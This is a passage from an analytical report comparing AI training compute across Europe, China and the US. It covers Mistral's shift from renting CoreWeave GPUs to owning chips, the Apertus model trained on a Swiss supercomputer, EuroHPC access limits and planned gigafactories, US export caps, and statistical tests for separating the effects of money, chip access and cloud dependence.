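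These arguments are about who holds power over Europe's AI, and they could be right even if renting never reduced Mistral's training compute. Mensch doesn't claim in the foreword that an American provider refused him chips. He also has a commercial interest in making these arguments. In March 2026, he said in CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* that governments and companies want their own AI environment "rather than depend on third-party cloud providers", and Mistral sells such environments.

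The company's remarks about scarcity are more directly relevant to training. Lacroix said in May 2026 that compute was getting "supply constrained" and that Mistral was building data centres partly to secure capacity for itself. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) justifies the Les Ulis site by citing risks in the supply of compute. By August, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) was calling capacity "scarce, fragmented, and difficult to secure". A shortage of chips to rent could well have limited Mistral's experiments in 2026. But Mistral does not allege in any of these statements that American providers treated it worse than their American customers, which the cloud explanation requires.

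From what is known, CoreWeave does not seem to have favoured American customers over Mistral. Mistral was among the first customers to get CoreWeave's GB200 racks. It received its first thousand Blackwell chips in the same month that IBM was installing thousands on the same cloud. IBM is a far larger American company and could pay for more.

A stronger argument is that renting left Mistral less money to buy its own chips. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GB300. Renting a B200 at $4.60 an hour, which Tencent may be paying in Japan, would cost that much after eighteen months of continuous use. Mistral rented from CoreWeave for more than two years. If it had bought chips in 2023 and kept them in use, it might have owned a useful cluster by 2025 for the same money, though an older and slower one.

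The increase in training compute after the move is only weak support for this view. Large 3 was trained on 3,000 H100-equivalents and Large 4 on 9,500, roughly three times as many, but the number of chips rose by only 27%, from 3,000 to 3,800. Nearly all the rest of the increase came from Blackwells being faster, and Mistral had already been renting Blackwells from CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave's page, they trained Mistral's models 2.5 times as fast as H200s did. So Mistral could in principle have had most of the improvement without its own data centre, if CoreWeave had enough Blackwells to rent.

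The timing doesn't distinguish the effect of owning compute from the effect of having more money either. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, between ordering its first chips and training Large 4, and borrowed the $830 million six months later. Both the cloud and money explanations predict larger training runs after that.

The risk of being cut off from American cloud providers had little visible effect on Mistral's training. Mistral kept renting from CoreWeave throughout 2025, and it approved its own cloud more than a year before the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that order made technological independence more urgent in Europe. Owning its chips protects Mistral if a cloud provider ends its contract, but the next generation of chips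 will also come from Nvidia, so a change in US export rules could still stop Mistral's growth.

### What renting made possible

Mistral had 15 employees when it began working with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023, and was too small to build a data centre. Even in 2025, with far more money and an existing site, Mistral took ten months to get from the decision to production use. If it had waited for its own hardware before training anything, its first models would have come out most of a year later, and probably later still, because it would have struggled to pay for the chips.

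Lacroix's remark about a delay of "a few months" supports choosing a good cloud provider more than it supports renting over owning. He was talking about "that kind of infrastructure" and also praised CoreWeave for having fewer interruptions than Mistral "would see elsewhere", so he was comparing CoreWeave at least partly with other clouds.

The stronger argument for renting is the price of a single run. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the rental price of an H100, the Large 3 run would have cost $7 million to $10 million. Buying the 3,000 chips would have cost about $75 million at Nvidia's average price for that generation, before servers, networking and a building. Mistral could have afforded that by late 2025, but it would have had to keep the chips busy for years to justify the purchase, and Blackwells were already replacing them.

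European clouds offered little alternative. In June 2025, Nvidia said the French provider Scaleway had the largest compute capacity of any European cloud, with "more than a thousand" chips of the H100's generation. That was perhaps a third of what Large 3 needed. This comes from a promotional post, however, and Fluidstack, a London company, was already helping to build Mistral's much larger cluster. A European start-up that wanted several thousand chips for a few months in 2024 or early 2025 would most naturally have gone to an American provider. Mistral did depend on American clouds, and for its first three years it could train models of this size only because of them.

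### Money and the size of the runs

Mistral had raised at least $3.9 billion by May 2026, including the loan, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The funding gap extends to Europe as a whole, which has 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the US, according to Mensch's playbook.

But Mistral could have afforded a training run several times larger for Large 4. The run used 3,800 chips for a total of about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $25 million at Tencent's price, and Mistral was aiming for revenue of €1 billion in 2026. Part of the reason for the model's modest size may be that Mistral sells mainly to companies and governments, many of which run its models on their own servers and want to keep the cost down.

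Money matters much more for a run the size of Grok 3, which would cost about half a billion dollars at $2 an hour per H100. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai have used 10–23% of their research compute for final training runs. At that share, Mistral would need a yearly research compute budget of $2 billion to $5 billion for a run this size, which is more than its revenue target and possibly more than it has raised in total. Easier access to chips would not have changed that, because Mistral's access was never restricted.

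Mistral also had to wait for credit. The March 2026 loan was its first, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). Linklaters calls it the first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips in Europe, meaning that the lenders rely mainly on the project for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. Before lenders offered such terms, a European start-up that wanted to own its chips had to buy them with its investors' money, while renting left that money free for salaries and experiments.

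Electricity can't explain much of why Mistral has trained with less compute so far. Running 44 megawatts for a year at an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour costs €39 million, about a twentieth of the loan. France has plenty of low-carbon power, and Nvidia counts more than 30 sites there that are ready for data centres. Power and grid connections could matter more at the AI campus planned near Paris, which has Mistral as a partner and is meant to reach 1.4 gigawatts.

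### Paying for 200 megawatts

Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. It has announced €4 billion of investment in data centres in France and Sweden, roughly Amazon's capital investment over five or six days. At $60,000 a chip and the present site's power use per chip, 200 megawatts would take about 82,000 chips and cost $4.9 billion, so the budget is about right for the 2027 target. By the same arithmetic, 1 gigawatt would cost around $25 billion, slightly more than the €20 billion valuation Mistral was reportedly discussing with investors in July 2026.

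Mistral is therefore raising part of the money from future users. In August 2026, it began selling "European Compute Units", which give customers access to capacity that it will build later. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that buyers commit for about five years and can't leave early. The first five buyers are the chip-machine maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so its order is weak evidence of wider demand, and the French state's interest isn't purely commercial either.

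The largest known commitment comes from an American cloud provider. In July, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion dollar commitment" by Microsoft to use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity. Microsoft took no new stake in Mistral, and Mensch wouldn't give details. Two years after Mistral turned to Azure for computing power, Microsoft is helping to pay for Mistral's data centres by renting from them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that American providers prevent European developers from building their own capacity.

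Digital Realty, an American data centre owner, is hosting a 10-megawatt cluster for Mistral on its Paris South campus, according to *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026). The cluster's size and the date of the announcement suggest that this is the site at Les Ulis. If so, Mistral owns chips there but rents the space from an American company.

Selling capacity in advance leaves Mistral with less for training its own models. At the present site's ratio of computing to power, 200 megawatts would support about 205,000 H100-equivalents. If Mistral could link all its sites and had no customers, these could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than the estimate for Grok 4. If it kept half of the capacity for a single run, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 3 used almost three years earlier.

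## Apertus and Europe's public supercomputers: training without a commercial cloud

Mistral had to raise billions before it could train on its own chips. Swiss researchers avoided American clouds more cheaply by training a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model in September 2025. Apertus took about as much compute to train as Mistral's models, which suggests that reliance on American cloud providers isn't what keeps European training runs small.

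### The size of the run

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give the figures for the larger of its two versions, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Apertus isn't a mixture of experts, so all 70 billion parameters count:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own count is 6.74 × 10^24 operations. This is 7% higher than the short formula's result because it includes operations that the formula leaves out, mainly those that relate the tokens in a passage to each other.

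The supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which combine a general-purpose processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. The training run used 2,048 to 4,096 of them, for a total of about 6 million chip-hours. If a GH200 has the same peak speed as an H100, utilisation was about 32%, close to the 34% that DeepSeek got from its H800s.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
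|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.5 |
| Apertus | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9–7.4 × 10^24 | 0.7–1.1 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 52 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 74 |
| Largest American runs of 2026 (outside estimates) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 190 |

Mistral released Large 3 three months after Apertus and probably trained it on an American cloud. Even if the compute estimate for Large 3 is off by a factor of two, training without a commercial cloud doesn't by itself lead to a large training run.

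A university project is only partly comparable to a start-up, because it has no customers to win and may never have aimed for the largest possible model. But Alps couldn't have supported a training run on the American scale anyway. If the Swiss team had used all 10,752 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have totalled 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 3.

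Excluding websites that opted out doesn't explain the size of the run either. The team removed text from websites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers, including older copies. This reduced its main English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and its multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. The team then filtered heavily for quality, but it started with far more text than the 15 trillion tokens it used.

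Avoiding a commercial cloud gave Apertus little independence from American companies. HPE built the Alps supercomputer with Nvidia chips, and engineers from both companies helped fix problems during the training.

### Sharing a machine with climate scientists

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes training a large model on a supercomputer that also runs weather forecasts and scientific simulations. The centre had set aside about 6,000 chips for AI work. To meet the release deadline, its engineers temporarily moved more over from other users, which they had to do by hand.

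Other users' work kept interfering with the training run because everyone shared the same storage system. An unrelated job could slow the training until the engineers moved the data to faster storage. The AI team also made files harder for others to access while it prepared the text. Its checks of websites' crawling preferences produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every scientist using the centre could have lost access to outside services.

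Supercomputing centres also limit how long a job may run, so that other users get a turn. The Swiss centre raised its limit to 48 hours for Apertus. A 90-day run therefore needs at least 45 consecutive jobs, each saving its progress before the next one starts. The centre gave the project its own queue, with spare machines in case of failures.

At full speed, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 4,096 chips could have finished in 59 days. The team thinks 90 days is realistic, which means losing about a third of the time. Not all of that loss comes from sharing the machine, since some of the worst problems were faults in Nvidia's drivers and in Linux that could also have affected a commercial cluster. Even without interruptions, the run would have been very small by American standards.

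### JUPITER and the AI factories

The EU, which doesn't include Switzerland, has its own supercomputer network. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, has bought 12 machines. The most powerful, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 world ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking is a poor measure of AI capacity because its test uses high-precision arithmetic that AI training doesn't need, and many commercial AI clusters don't take part.

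JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200s and is almost certainly the machine Agence Europe means when it says Europe's most powerful "AI factory" has 25,000 processors. An AI factory is a supercomputing centre that helps companies and researchers develop AI, with EU support. Many of the 19 AI factories lacked the hardware for this at the start of 2026. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026), a presentation from that January, lists ten whose new systems had yet to arrive. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

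JUPITER is a little over half the size of Mistral's site near Paris, measured in H100-equivalents. A developer with all of JUPITER for 90 days could perform 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is three times the estimated training compute of ByteDance's Doubao-pro and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 3.

*Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that EuroHPC's machines were poorly designed for training general-purpose models and had no more than a few thousand Nvidia chips. JUPITER has since made the chip count out of date, and the Apertus training run reached normal utilisation on a scientific supercomputer, though only after much extra engineering. Bruegel's other objection holds up better. A start-up that trains a model on a public machine still needs chips to serve its users, and it can't count on getting them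 from EuroHPC, so it may end up renting from an American provider.

### Who gets the time

No developer gets all of JUPITER for 90 days. EuroHPC divides computing time among many applicants, and companies developing AI can together use at most 30% of its share. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation for users, sets out what one company can ask for:

| Access mode | Chip-hours | Duration |
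|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months |

The largest allocation is 40% of what Apertus used, and slightly less than the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek needed to pre-train V3. Spread over three months, it would keep about 1,100 chips running continuously. The same number of chip-hours would provide less training on one of the network's older machines.

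This is a reasonable way to run a public supercomputer. Several countries paid for the machines, and climate researchers, physicists and drug developers all have a claim on them. Giving one model three months of exclusive use would stop everyone else's work on the machine. A committee would have to defend that choice before knowing whether the model was any good, whereas a company that owns its chips can take the same risk without outside approval.

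The EU has tried to make exceptions through competitions. AI-BOOST's earlier *Large AI Grand Challenge* gave each winner 2 million chip-hours to use over a year. The latest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The European Commission announced in June that a group led by the Italian company Domyn had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

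How much training 2.5% allows depends on the size of the network. Suppose it amounts to 50,000 H100-equivalents, about twice JUPITER. The winner would then have the equivalent of 1,250 H100s for a year, or 31.5 million seconds:

1,250 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice Apertus's total but less than a twentieth of Grok 3's. Even with a network twice as large, the run would be well under a tenth the size of Grok 3's.

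The competition asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters, but they don't all have to be active for each token. EUROPA's model will have about 500 billion and should appear in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). If all of them were active, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train it on only about 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as Apertus was trained on. A mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters could be trained on about 65 trillion tokens using the same compute. EUROPA will probably need this design, which the organisers encouraged.

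It will also be a big step up for Domyn. In October 2026, the company released a 4-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, an Italian EuroHPC machine. The training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used for Apertus.

### Seven gigafactories

The EU's plan for much larger sites is the "gigafactory". In July 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven. The sites will open in two phases, and Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) defines their size relative to Europe's leading AI factory. With 25,000 chips as the baseline, the plan looks like this:

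| | Chips per site, first phase | Chips per site, second phase | EU funding per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller sites | At least 25,000 | At least 75,000 | Up to €500 million |
| Up to three larger sites | Up to 50,000 | At least 100,000 | Up to €1 billion |

Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) reports at least 100,000 chips for every site, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also gives a figure of 75,000 for the smaller sites.

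The seven sites would have a total of 600,000 chips if each were built at the minimum size for the second phase. If all the chips were Blackwells, they would equal 1.5 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the total, but OpenAI is buying those too.

Most of the project's funding isn't certain yet. Its announced cost is €30 billion, roughly the price of 600,000 chips at $60,000 each, the price implied by Mistral's loan. The EU and its member states would pay up to €10 billion, and private investors would pay the rest. But only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, enough for the EU's share of the first phase. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on a budget that starts in 2028.

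EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A larger site with 50,000 Blackwells could then perform about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 3 over three years earlier. But no developer may get a whole site for that long, because EuroHPC will buy computing time from the operators and share it among public and private users, much as it does now. The operators could presumably sell the rest to a single European developer, if one could afford it.

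Europe will still rely on American chips for its gigafactories. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

### The American caps that never took effect

Europe's access to those chips depends on US policy, which briefly threatened to restrict it. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule let 18 close allies keep buying advanced chips with few restrictions. These included the UK, Norway and ten EU members, among them France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. Switzerland and the other 17 EU members, including Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states, faced caps.

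From 2025 to 2027, each capped country could import chips equivalent to up to about 50,000 H100s (a combined TPP of 790 million). Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year didn't count towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could apply for larger allowances of their own.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the change to the new Trump administration and to protests from industry and allied governments. Most of the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access removed it.

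The caps can't explain the size of Apertus. Alps was already running in early 2024, and its 10,752 chips would have used only about a fifth of Switzerland's allowance even if they had counted towards it. Mistral and JUPITER are in countries that the rule exempted. The rule could have delayed European training only indirectly, for example if a buyer in Austria or Poland postponed an order between January and May 2025 because of the coming limit. Six of the ten AI factories still waiting for new systems in January 2026 are in countries the rule would have capped, but a machine the size of Alps would have fitted easily under any of their caps, and public procurement is slow enough to explain the wait.

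Enforced caps would have mattered more for a larger project. Even if a Swiss developer had obtained the country's entire allowance of 50,000 H100s, it could have performed only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, less than half of Grok 3's training compute. No European developer with published figures has come close to using that much compute, so the caps would have limited larger projects Europe might attempt, not the ones already under way.

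BIS could still impose similar limits. When it removed the caps, it kept the worldwide scope of a related rule, which gives it authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off allied countries too. European governments therefore can't assume that an alliance will protect their supply of chips.

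## What the cases share, where they differ and which tests would separate the explanations

Apertus and Mistral Large 3 are useful to compare because, unlike most pairs of models, they differ mainly in where their computing came from. The table lists the training runs with usable estimates, plus two American runs for reference.

| Training run | Access to advanced chips | American cloud | Money | Training compute (FLOP) |
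|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Restricted, slowed-down H800s | None | Wealthy founder | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max (2025) | Restricted at home, rented abroad | Apparently little | Plenty | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance Doubao-pro | Restricted at home, rented abroad | Some, from Oracle | Plenty | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Chinese chips, by its own account | None | Large company | 1.0 × 10^25 |
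| Moonshot Kimi K3 (2026) | Disputed | Unknown | Start-up | 1.7–2.4 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | Restricted | Unknown | Limited until 2026 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Apertus (2025) | Unrestricted | None | Public funding | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Unrestricted | Probably all | Limited | 4.9–7.4 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Unrestricted | None | More, partly borrowed | 0.6–2.4 × 10^25 |
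| OpenAI GPT-5 (2025) | Unrestricted | Nearly all | Plenty | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| xAI Grok 3 (2025) | Unrestricted | Own data centres | Plenty | 3.5 × 10^26 |

MiniMax is missing because it hasn't published enough to estimate a single run.

None of the estimates for Chinese and European runs exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developers faced very different obstacles. The size of the runs was also partly a choice, since DeepSeek could have run its chips for longer and Mistral used only about a fifth of its site for Large 4.

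### Pairs that differ mainly in one respect

Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5 are the best pair for isolating the effect of money. Both came out in 2025, and both developers could use any Nvidia chip and rented compute from American companies. GPT-5 took about 9 to 13 times as much training compute, but the estimate of its compute is "speculative", so the true ratio could be close to one or well over a hundred.

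The closest pair for testing the effect of chip access is Doubao-pro and Grok 3. Both developers have plenty of money, but Grok 3 was trained with fourteen times as much compute. However, ByteDance's budget of up to $70 billion is for 2026, and the company may have had less to spend when it trained Doubao-pro. xAI also chose an unusually large training run by American standards.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's efficient models as an adjustment to export controls. That may be right, but Mistral, which faced no such controls, built Large 3, a model very similar to DeepSeek's V3, with only about twice as much compute.

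Alibaba and Mistral differ in chip access, money and choice of cloud provider, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI can't show this either.

The table lacks a developer outside the US with OpenAI's money and unrestricted access to chips. If such a developer existed in Europe and still trained small models, neither lack of money nor export controls could explain their size. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of being European from the effect of having less money.

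### Timing

The timing test is whether the gap widens after a rule changes. So far it counts against the controls as the original cause, since Chinese growth slowed in October 2021, a year before the first chip rule. Epoch AI estimated margins of error for its trend lines by repeating its whole fitting procedure 1,000 times on resampled data. The same method could show how certain the date of the slowdown is, and that date matters more here than the exact growth rate.

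Stockpiles also make the date of a rule a poor guide to when the supply of chips changed. DeepSeek, for example, acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions, according to The Wire China.

Looser export rules can be just as misleading. The US agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of the chips had reached mainland China by November 2026. The size of Chinese training runs in that period would therefore show little about the effect of the policy change, because most of the chips hadn't arrived.

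The effects of the November 2026 remote-access rule are also hard to date. Ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring its partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers went further after the rule and refused to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Researchers should therefore date the change by when developers lost or gained chips, and compare that date with the start of a training run, which is often months before the model's release.

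### China against Europe

A difference-in-differences comparison uses Europe to estimate what would have happened in China without the controls. It divides one growth rate by another:

effect = (China after ÷ China before) ÷ (Europe after ÷ Europe before)

Suppose the largest Chinese training run triples in size after an export rule takes effect, while the largest European one quadruples. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 0.75, so the rule would have made the largest Chinese run a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. This estimate is valid only if the largest runs in both regions would have grown at the same rate without the rule.

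There are too few models for a precise answer. If each of the four estimates is accurate to within a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result is accurate only to within a factor of about nine. Losing all rented compute would reduce Chinese companies' total compute by roughly a third, which is too small an effect to detect with that margin of error. The method works better with large samples. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) use it in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* to study the finances of firms under US controls, with as many firms as they could find in a commercial database.

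Europe also lacks a good baseline from before the export controls. Mistral was founded in April 2023, six months after the first chip rule, and its growth since then reflects its funding as much as its access to chips. Because Mistral started from nothing, its growth is a poor guide to how fast Alibaba would have grown without the controls.

Slow construction in Europe is another reason to doubt that the two regions would have kept pace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre typically takes 24 months from approval to operation in the US and 42 months in Germany, so a German site approved in January 2023 would have opened in July 2026. Europe faced no export controls but had to wait for permits and grid connections, so comparing it with China could make the controls look less harmful than they were.

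The rules may also affect Europe directly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If European developers buy or rent these chips, the rules will raise Europe's compute while lowering China's, and comparing the two regions will exaggerate how much China lost.

### Substitution

If the controls matter, Chinese companies should turn to rented or smuggled chips when they lose legal imports. There is some evidence that they do. Operators in Singapore reported more Chinese demand after the H20 ban of April 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

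That increase of about 320,000 H100-equivalents is larger than the 220,000 in H20s that China had imported before the ban, so on this estimate smuggling more than replaced the H20. The estimate isn't independent evidence that the ban caused the rise, though, because Epoch AI's model allows for larger sales per smuggler during the ban, to fit press reports of very large dealers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were also becoming available at the time, which would have increased smuggling even without the ban.

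Switching to other suppliers shows that companies wanted chips, but not that they wanted them for training. A company with a fixed budget would also look for another seller if it lost its first one. Checking whether a company's total supply falls is more useful, because a fall would mean the other sources couldn't make up for the loss.

Nobody can measure the total of rented and smuggled compute well enough to answer the question. King's upper bound for rented compute is 13 times the lower bound. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2, that would be 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is above Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. The two figures may cover different periods, and older chips would provide less compute for the same power.

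Trade records could help because governments publish them regularly. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap that widened after each new restriction would suggest smuggling was replacing legal imports. But China records where goods were made and other countries may record where they sent them, so gaps can appear without any smuggling. The figures also include ordinary servers.

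### Prices

Prices are better at separating a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. If Chinese companies simply couldn't afford more chips, they wouldn't bid the price above what Americans pay. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, give prices for the same eight-chip server in both countries:

| | Price in China | Price in the US | Chinese mark-up |
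|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | $500,000 | 17% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1.02 million) | $550,000 | 86% |

The mark-ups use April's exchange rate for both dates. By November, Downing was reporting a black-market price of $2.8 million. If this was for the same server and the American price hadn't changed, Chinese buyers were paying five times that American price.

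Rents have lagged behind server prices, possibly because owners had bought their servers before the price rose. Pan and colleagues report rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server, or about $4.80 an hour per chip. Tencent may be paying about $4.60 for the slightly older B200 in Japan. An owner charging 190,000 yuan a month would recover the cost of a server in 21 months at the late-2025 price, compared with 37 months at the April price.

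Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* reported that servers with eight A100s rented for 40% less in China than in the US, and attributed the discount to smuggling. At that time, the controls were barely noticeable to anyone who needed only A100s. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* later cited a Financial Times survey showing that Chinese rents had reached or passed American ones.

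The export controls don't explain every price rise in China, because GPU rental prices have risen generally. One-year H100 rentals rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Comparing Chinese and American prices on the same date removes this general increase, but not the effect of Beijing's import restrictions, which raise prices in China in the same way as the American export controls.

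The buyers in Pan and colleagues' report mainly wanted B300s to serve users, so even a high mark-up doesn't show that a shortage of chips limited training.

Comparing prices could also test the cloud explanation. If American providers charged a developer in Paris more than one in San Francisco for the same chips and contract length, that would support the claim that they limit supply to foreigners. There is no public data for this comparison.

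### Leaving the cloud

The ownership test is whether a developer's training compute rises once it stops renting hardware. Mistral is the only case in the table, and its result is weakly positive. Large 4 used about three times as much hardware as Large 3, measured in H100-equivalents, but mostly because the chips were newer.

Developers tend to buy chips when they have just raised money, so more cases like Mistral wouldn't help much. A fairer comparison would be with a developer that raised a similar amount at the same time but kept renting. Researchers could also compare the price per hour of using the same generation of chips before and after a developer switched from renting to owning. That would show whether ownership made computing cheaper, but not whether a cloud provider had been rationing it.

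### Breaking two gaps into four parts

The hardware formula can show where a gap in training compute lies. The ratio between two runs, A and B, is the product of four smaller ratios:

A ÷ B = (chips ratio) × (speed ratio) × (utilisation ratio) × (duration ratio)

The three training runs below are all from 2026. The American value is the rough outside estimate for the year's largest runs. Each ratio is the American value divided by the Chinese or European one.

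| | American run | LongCat-2.0 | Ratio | Mistral Large 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 | 3,800 | 53 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 5.3 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.8 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 18% | 2.2 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Duration (days) | 90 | 35 | 2.6 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 120 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 63 |

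The total for the American run differs slightly from the usual 1.3 × 10^27 because of rounding. It is also based on 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. If the American developers used 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, both overall ratios would halve.

All four terms contribute to LongCat-2.0's shortfall, with chip speed contributing the most, followed by the number of chips. For Large 4, nearly all of the gap comes from the number of chips, since each of Mistral's Blackwells is faster than an H100. But if Large 4 was trained on only 20 to 30 trillion tokens, utilisation was 12–18% instead of 40%, and the overall ratio rises to between 140 and 210.

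The 18% figure for LongCat-2.0 is based on the assumption that Meituan used Huawei's 910B. If it used a different chip, the speed and utilisation terms would both change, but their product would stay the same.

These ratios show where the shortfall arises, but not why. Meituan may have used 50,000 chips because Huawei couldn't supply more, because more would have cost too much, or because it needed its other chips to serve users. Slow chips are the clearest sign of export controls, but Beijing also encourages companies to buy Chinese chips. Meituan probably chose how long to train. If it had trained for 90 days, the overall ratio would have fallen from 120 to 47.

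The 53-fold difference in chip count is the product of two smaller differences. The American run used 11 times as many chips as the 18,000 at Mistral's whole site, and the site has 4.7 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4. Money could explain the first difference. The second depends on which chips were ready and what else Mistral wanted to do with them.

The terms also affect each other. A developer with slow chips can use more of them, but a larger cluster fails more often and may have lower utilisation. Removing export controls would therefore change several terms at once, and the table can't show by how much. To estimate this, we would need to know what the same developer would have done with better access to chips.

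### The missing records

Cloud providers' customer records would help most. They could show how many chips each customer rented, of which type, for how long, and where its parent company is based. Records of refused requests would be even more useful for testing the cloud explanation, because signed contracts leave out the developers that a provider turned away. Quarterly totals by country would be enough for most purposes and wouldn't expose individual customers.

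King doesn't know of any provider that shares such figures with the US government. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs to require providers to identify their customers. Tan warns that even then, shell companies could hide who was renting, and customers could spread a training run over several providers. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers compute, although they have the technical means to do so. Their records might therefore show who rented 10,000 chips but not whether those chips trained a model.

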